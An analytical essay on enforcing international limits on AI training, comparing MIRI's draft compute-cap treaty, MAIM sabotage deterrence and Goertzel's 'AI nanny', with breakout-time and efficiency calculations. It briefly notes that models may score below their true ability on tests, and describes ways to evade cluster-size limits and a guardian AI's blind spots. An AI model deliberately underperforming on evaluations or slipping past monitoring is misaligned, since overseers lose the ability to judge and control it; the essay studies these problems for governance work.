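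The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, thinks that superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets out its draft treaty article by article. The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or training an existing model further with more than 10²³. Training runs above 10²² would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and a new international technical body could pause these runs. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored facility.

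MIRI chose to limit compute because nobody can measure what a model can do until after training, when it may be too late. MIRI does not claim to know where the danger begins. In a post explaining the numbers, it says current frontier models are not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, and it deliberately set the cap below them. A developer at the cap would therefore start some distance from the danger, though nobody knows how far.

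In 2012, the computer scientist Ben Goertzel proposed a third kind of enforcer, an "AI nanny". This AI would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, connect to a worldwide surveillance system, and command a large force of robots. Its designers would strongly inhibit it from changing its goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence. It would block technologies that threatened its mission, and within 200 years it would hand over power to a more intelligent AI.

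| Proposal | Trigger | Who measures | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | A project that a rival considers destabilizing | Each rival state | Sabotage, up to strikes on data centers |
| MIRI's treaty | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, or credible evidence of work on superintelligence | American and Chinese inspectors and a technical body | More monitoring, sanctions and, in an emergency, cyber or military action |
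| AI nanny | A technology that threatens the nanny's mission | The nanny itself | Direct intervention |

Only MIRI's treaty gives developers a number they could check their own work against.

### Why developers would build up to a compute cap

A more capable model is worth more to its owner right up to the cap. If inspectors count operations accurately, a developer that stops at half the cap gives up capability and is no safer from punishment. Nvidia faced a similarly clear limit and designed a chip that scored 1.3 percent below it. Many companies could also reach MIRI's cap, because training with 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars.

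Fear of rivals adds to the pressure to stay close to the cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A treaty would reduce that fear, but a government might still want its developers near the cap in case the treaty collapsed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments may misjudge who is ahead.

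Being close to the cap also shortens a later dash to a dangerous model, but may not shorten it by much. Suppose the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP and models become dangerous at 10²⁶. A developer with a model at the cap has done only a tenth of the computation and needs another 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and the developer gets 40 percent of that in practice, 10,000 chips would cover the gap in about 260 days, and 100,000 chips would cover it in about 26 days.

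Starting from nothing, the 10,000 chips would need 289 days, so already having a model at the cap saves only 29 days. A state that stops at 60 percent enrichment has done 97 percent of the work of reaching weapons grade, whereas in AI the last tenfold increase in compute is nine-tenths of the work. A developer's breakout time therefore depends much more on how many chips it has than on the size of its existing model. A company with a small model and 100,000 chips could reach the danger level sooner than a company with a model at the cap and 10,000 chips.

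An enforcer would have to act within that time. MIRI's draft gives a government five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected violation. Five days is about a fifth of the breakout time with 100,000 chips.

### How long a fixed cap would last

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the compute required falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a fixed cap on compute would permit models as capable as ones that would have needed 27 times the cap at the start.

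The threefold figure now looks too low. Anson Ho, who worked on the study behind it, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Counting all stages of training, Ho's best guess is a tenfold gain each year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50 times. At that tenfold rate, a fixed cap would permit 1,000 times the effective compute after three years.

Other estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found gains of two to six times a year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a doubling every 4.5 months, or about 6.3 times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its estimate of 60 times a year on the least compute any model has used to reach each level of capability, though its author expects about 20 times for the following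 year.

The table applies some of these rates to the example, in which the danger level starts at ten times the cap.

| Efficiency gain per year | Time until a model at the cap is dangerous | Effective compute permitted after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (low end of Ho's range) | 3 years 4 months | 8 times the original |
| 3 times (older estimate) | 2 years 1 month | 27 times |
| 6.3 times (doubling every 4.5 months) | 1 year 3 months | 256 times |
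| 10 times (Ho's best guess) | 1 year | 1,000 times |
| 50 times (high end of Ho's range) | 7 months | 125,000 times |

A developer that obeyed the cap throughout would thus cross the danger level without breaking any rule, probably within a year or two.

These rates come from a period when developers were also using more compute every year, so progress under a cap might be slower. Ho points to evidence that some innovations save more compute in larger training runs. In one experiment, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. If developers could not increase the size of their runs, they would miss some of these gains.

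Much of the remaining progress probably comes from better data, including text generated by stronger models to train weaker ones. A cap would prevent developers from training stronger models, but they could still train on text from models that existed before the cap. AI systems that do research could speed up the search for more efficient methods, so progress could also exceed the old rate.

Chips accumulate during a pause too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between a leading country and one six months behind. Both stop improving their models, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. At the start of the pause, the second country would need 12 months to catch up with the leader in secret. Two years later, it would need less than six.

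A country with less time to respond to cheating has to monitor more closely, which costs more. In Gan's example, after about 19 months the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. The numbers are illustrative, and a country that valued the agreement more would keep it for longer. But monitoring costs would rise during any pause that let chips accumulate.

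### Why some developers would stop well short

Developers would have to be more cautious if the enforcer judged capability rather than compute, because they can't predict exactly what a training run will produce. Suppose a developer's forecasts of effective compute are typically off by a factor of about three in either direction. To keep the chance of accidentally crossing the trigger to about 2 percent, it would have to aim for a tenth of the trigger level. Like a state facing an enforcer with imprecise intelligence, the developer would restrain itself without ever appearing close to the trigger.

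Capability can also jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. A similar discovery could take a developer from a tenth of the danger level to almost three-quarters of it without new chips or any other change an inspector could see.

Tests after training would also leave some doubt about what a model can do. They may miss abilities that appear with better tools or instructions, and models may score below their true ability. An enforcer that knew this would have reason to set its trigger lower than the test results alone suggested.

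### Growth in directions the cap does not cover

A developer that stops at a compute cap may keep advancing in other ways, as Iran added centrifuges while it limited its stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent. It can improve its algorithms and data, or let a finished model do more computation on each problem. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls the effect of this extra computation speculative but says inspectors might have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them. It adds that dangerous amounts of this computation may need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching.

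Developers could also get around the limit on cluster size by linking many small clusters. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. A hundred such clusters, each small enough to escape monitoring, could together do it in 7.3 days if the connections between them caused no delay. The chips would cost about $50 million. Real connections would slow the work, but researchers are getting better at training across distant sites. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size limit, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that such training produces.

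We should therefore expect developers to cluster near the limits on whatever the enforcer measures. Many training runs might end just below 10²⁴ FLOP and many owners might stop at 16 chips, while total capability kept rising.

### Why some would not stop at all

The United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, both have nuclear weapons. MIRI's draft would allow carefully limited military action as a last resort, but neither country could bomb the other's data centers without risking a nuclear war. As with North Korea's artillery, the danger of retaliation would protect each country's AI program even before it produced anything. Each country may therefore doubt that the other would carry out a threat to attack.

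Companies and weaker states are easier to stop. A government can fine a company on its own territory, seize its chips or cut off its power without starting a war. A cap would probably restrain a company whose government meant to enforce it, but do much less to restrain that government.

A very large prize would also weaken deterrence. In the earlier model, a state gains by risking a ruinous strike if the risk is below 36 percent when the prize for finishing a bomb is 10 units, and below 80 percent when the prize is 100. Some governments may see superintelligence as a prize of that size, because they expect whoever gets it first to dominate everyone else.

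Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that fear of a shared catastrophe may not stop AI developers from deploying a dangerous system. Suppose two developers are racing to deploy a superhuman AI. The first to deploy spends 20 units and wins 100 if the AI is safe, while the other gets nothing. There is a 30 percent chance that the AI causes a catastrophe in which each developer loses 1,000. A developer that expects its rival to deploy loses 300 on average by waiting and 250 by going first. If each lost 10,000 in a catastrophe instead, going first would still be better by 50 units, because both developers suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it.

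Both would be better off if neither deployed, so the argument depends on each expecting the other to deploy. Tan contrasts this with earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who modeled the choice before a race begins and found that both sides may hold back if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. An enforcer that could reliably stop the rival would remove much of the reason to race, even if it never punished anyone.

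### Can states deter each other with sabotage?

MAIM would put developers in a position like Iraq's before the Osirak strike. They would know that a rival objected to their project but not which step would provoke an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that MAIM's red lines are unclear and hard to monitor, and that states may not believe the threats. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments have to see how far their rivals have got, which is harder than MAIM assumes.

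Wildeford adds in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that victims may struggle to identify the attacker and that the sabotage may not work. Covert attacks may also fail to show developers where the limit is. If a hidden cyberattack makes a training run fail, the engineers may blame a software fault and start again, without learning that they had exceeded an enforcer's limit.

Sabotage would also have to come before a dangerous model exists. A strike on an enrichment plant can still delay a bomb if the state has not yet made enough material for one. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner can copy it, and destroying the data center that trained it may accomplish little. Barnett notes that the trained parameters of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

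Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. A decision-maker who has not heard of the threat, or does not take it seriously, could exceed the limit and start a conflict. The two authors also expect the deterrence to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will make dangerous projects smaller and harder to find.

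Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They say capable states would threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, so the useful question is how to make those threats less likely to cause a war. They see unclear red lines as a problem for governments to fix by talking to each other and agreeing on inspections.

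That reply's claim that states will be tempted to act is stronger than its claim that they will go through with it, which has less support in the nuclear record. Israel attacked Iraq and Syria, which had few ways to retaliate, but the United States did not bomb North Korea's reactor in 1994. It had also considered attacking China's nuclear program before China's first test in 1964 and decided against it.

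Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think states can probably see and sabotage each other's largest projects currently, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips. But MAIM requires security that keeps terrorists from stealing a model while still letting rival governments in. A government that expects sabotage has a strong reason to improve its security, which would weaken MAIM.

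Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an unrestrained race would also raise the danger of war, so their objection about war counts against MAIM mainly if a treaty is achievable. Hatz's review of 43 works that apply nuclear lessons to AI, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), describes a related argument by Boudreaux and colleagues. They hold that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. If AI follows the same course, a period of mutual threats might come before a treaty.

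MAIM in its original form would probably not produce a tight cluster. Some governments would hold back by different amounts, and others would put their work underground or spread it over many sites, as Iraq did after 1981. If the rivals agreed on numerical red lines, developers would have a known limit to build up to, and MAIM would start to produce the same clustering as a treaty.

### An enforcer more capable than the developers

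An enforcer like Goertzel's nanny might measure far more accurately than human inspectors. In the earlier model, cutting the enforcer's error from 1 to 0.1 would raise a state's best stopping point from 6.0 to 7.7, close to the trigger at 8. AI developers would cluster more tightly just below the trigger under a more accurate enforcer, provided it announced the trigger and kept to it.

AI developers clustered just below the trigger might be less dangerous than nuclear states in the same position, because the danger depends on how long a dash takes compared with how quickly the enforcer can respond. Human governments could easily spend 26 days arguing about evidence. An AI enforcer that detected a forbidden training run within minutes and could switch off the chips would have little reason to care how close the developer had been the day before.

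The enforcer might also judge intentions well enough to treat developers differently, as Washington does with Japan and Iran. A developer could then win more freedom by being trustworthy, and a single cap would matter less. But developers would find it harder to know their own limits, and the enforcer could act on suspicions that nobody else could check.

The enforcer would have to stay more capable than the developers it monitors. Goertzel wanted his version, an AI nanny, to have strong inhibitions against rapid self-improvement, so that people could trust it to remain what they had built. If developers below the trigger became ten times more efficient each year, they would gradually catch up. The nanny would then have to restrict their research, improve itself faster than planned, or accept that it would eventually miss something. Developers could also use their own permitted AI systems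 to look for its blind spots.

It is also hard to see who could hold such an enforcer to a promise not to punish those who comply. Staying below 90 percent enrichment did not protect Iran from attack, and people under a much more capable AI would have even less power to object if it lowered the limit or punished those who stayed below it. Goertzel proposed that an AI nanny should avoid actions a strong majority of humans would oppose, but that safeguard works only if its designers manage to build it in.

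Someone would also have to build the guardian AI first. It would be more intelligent than humans, so it would exceed the limit that MIRI wants to set, and a rival might reasonably see the project as a bid for dominance and sabotage it. A guardian AI could therefore probably enforce limits only after its builders had won the race that the limits were supposed to prevent, or after the leading states had agreed to build it together.

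### Keeping developers away from the limit

The simplest response to more efficient algorithms is to lower the cap. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could do this. The technical body in MIRI's proposed treaty could also lower its thresholds, and its director could make emergency changes for up to 30 days. After that, the treaty's council would have to approve them by consensus, so either the United States or China could block a lower cap, perhaps because its own developers were close to the old one.

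A falling cap would soon reach ordinary computers. To offset tenfold efficiency gains each year, MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²¹ in three years. With threefold gains, it would take a little over six years to fall that far. By MIRI's figures, a single H100 can perform 10²¹ operations in about 12 days. A typical home computer would take five weeks to four months, and inspectors could hardly monitor every household.

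Developers who expected a lower cap next year would also hurry to train up to this year's, and they would keep the resulting models. Announcing cuts in advance would make planning easier but give developers more reason to hurry. An enforcer could require new permission to run older models, though it would be very hard to check that nobody had kept a copy.

MIRI therefore combines the cap with limits on cluster size and on research. Its draft restricts work that would greatly reduce the compute needed for powerful AI, and inspectors would check that monitored training runs used only methods on an approved list. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They also think governments could interview these people and protect whistleblowers. Enforcement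 would become much harder if AI systems could do the research themselves.

Setting several limits at once leaves fewer gaps. The 2015 agreement with Iran did this by restricting both uranium and centrifuges. But more limits also make an agreement harder to negotiate and easier to break by accident. A country that refused inspections of its military data centers, for example, could undermine the whole arrangement even if it had nothing to hide.

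Negotiators could instead aim for a minimum breakout time. In the example, a developer with a model at the cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would need a year to reach 10²⁶ if it had about 7,100 chips. Limiting chips would address the main cause of a fast dash, but large developers need far more chips than that to serve their customers. Scher and colleagues considered shutting down existing chips and the factories that make them, which might give a decade or more of warning. They chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using existing AI, and to rely on inspectors to notice a violation when it begins.

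Penalties could also rise in steps. Nobody is likely to bomb a data center because a company used 2 percent too much compute, and a developer that knows this may ignore an enforcer whose only threat is an attack. MIRI's draft lets the council order more monitoring, make an offender give up hardware or call for sanctions before any country uses force. The early penalties still have to outweigh what the developer gains from the violation. Otherwise a rich developer will accept them and keep breaking the rules, as it could with the fines in today's laws.

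An enforcer can also reward states for staying far below the trigger. Suppose a perfectly informed enforcer in the earlier model offered a state 1.5 units for giving up each of the last three steps below the trigger. The state would do best to stop at 5 instead of just under 8, and it would receive 9.5 units in total instead of almost 8. For AI, the reward could be access to computing power, other countries' models or a share of the profits. But a state may build up its program to be rewarded for scaling it back.

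Tan recommends sharing the gains from winning the race, which would help even if developers could not see how close their rivals were. In the example of two racing developers, the advantage of going first disappears if the winner must give the loser about 36 percent of the gains. But the winner would have to keep this promise after winning, and it might be impossible to make a country with a decisive lead in AI do so. Tan also favors making developers liable for harm, which raises the cost of deploying an unsafe system, though courts could not collect damages if the system caused human extinction.

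In Gan's model, an agreement to pause stays worthwhile for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about 32 months. If both countries instead commit to verified safety research during the pause, it extends to about 25. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a pause from 2035 to 2040. In Gan's model, neither measure alone would sustain the agreement for three of those five years.
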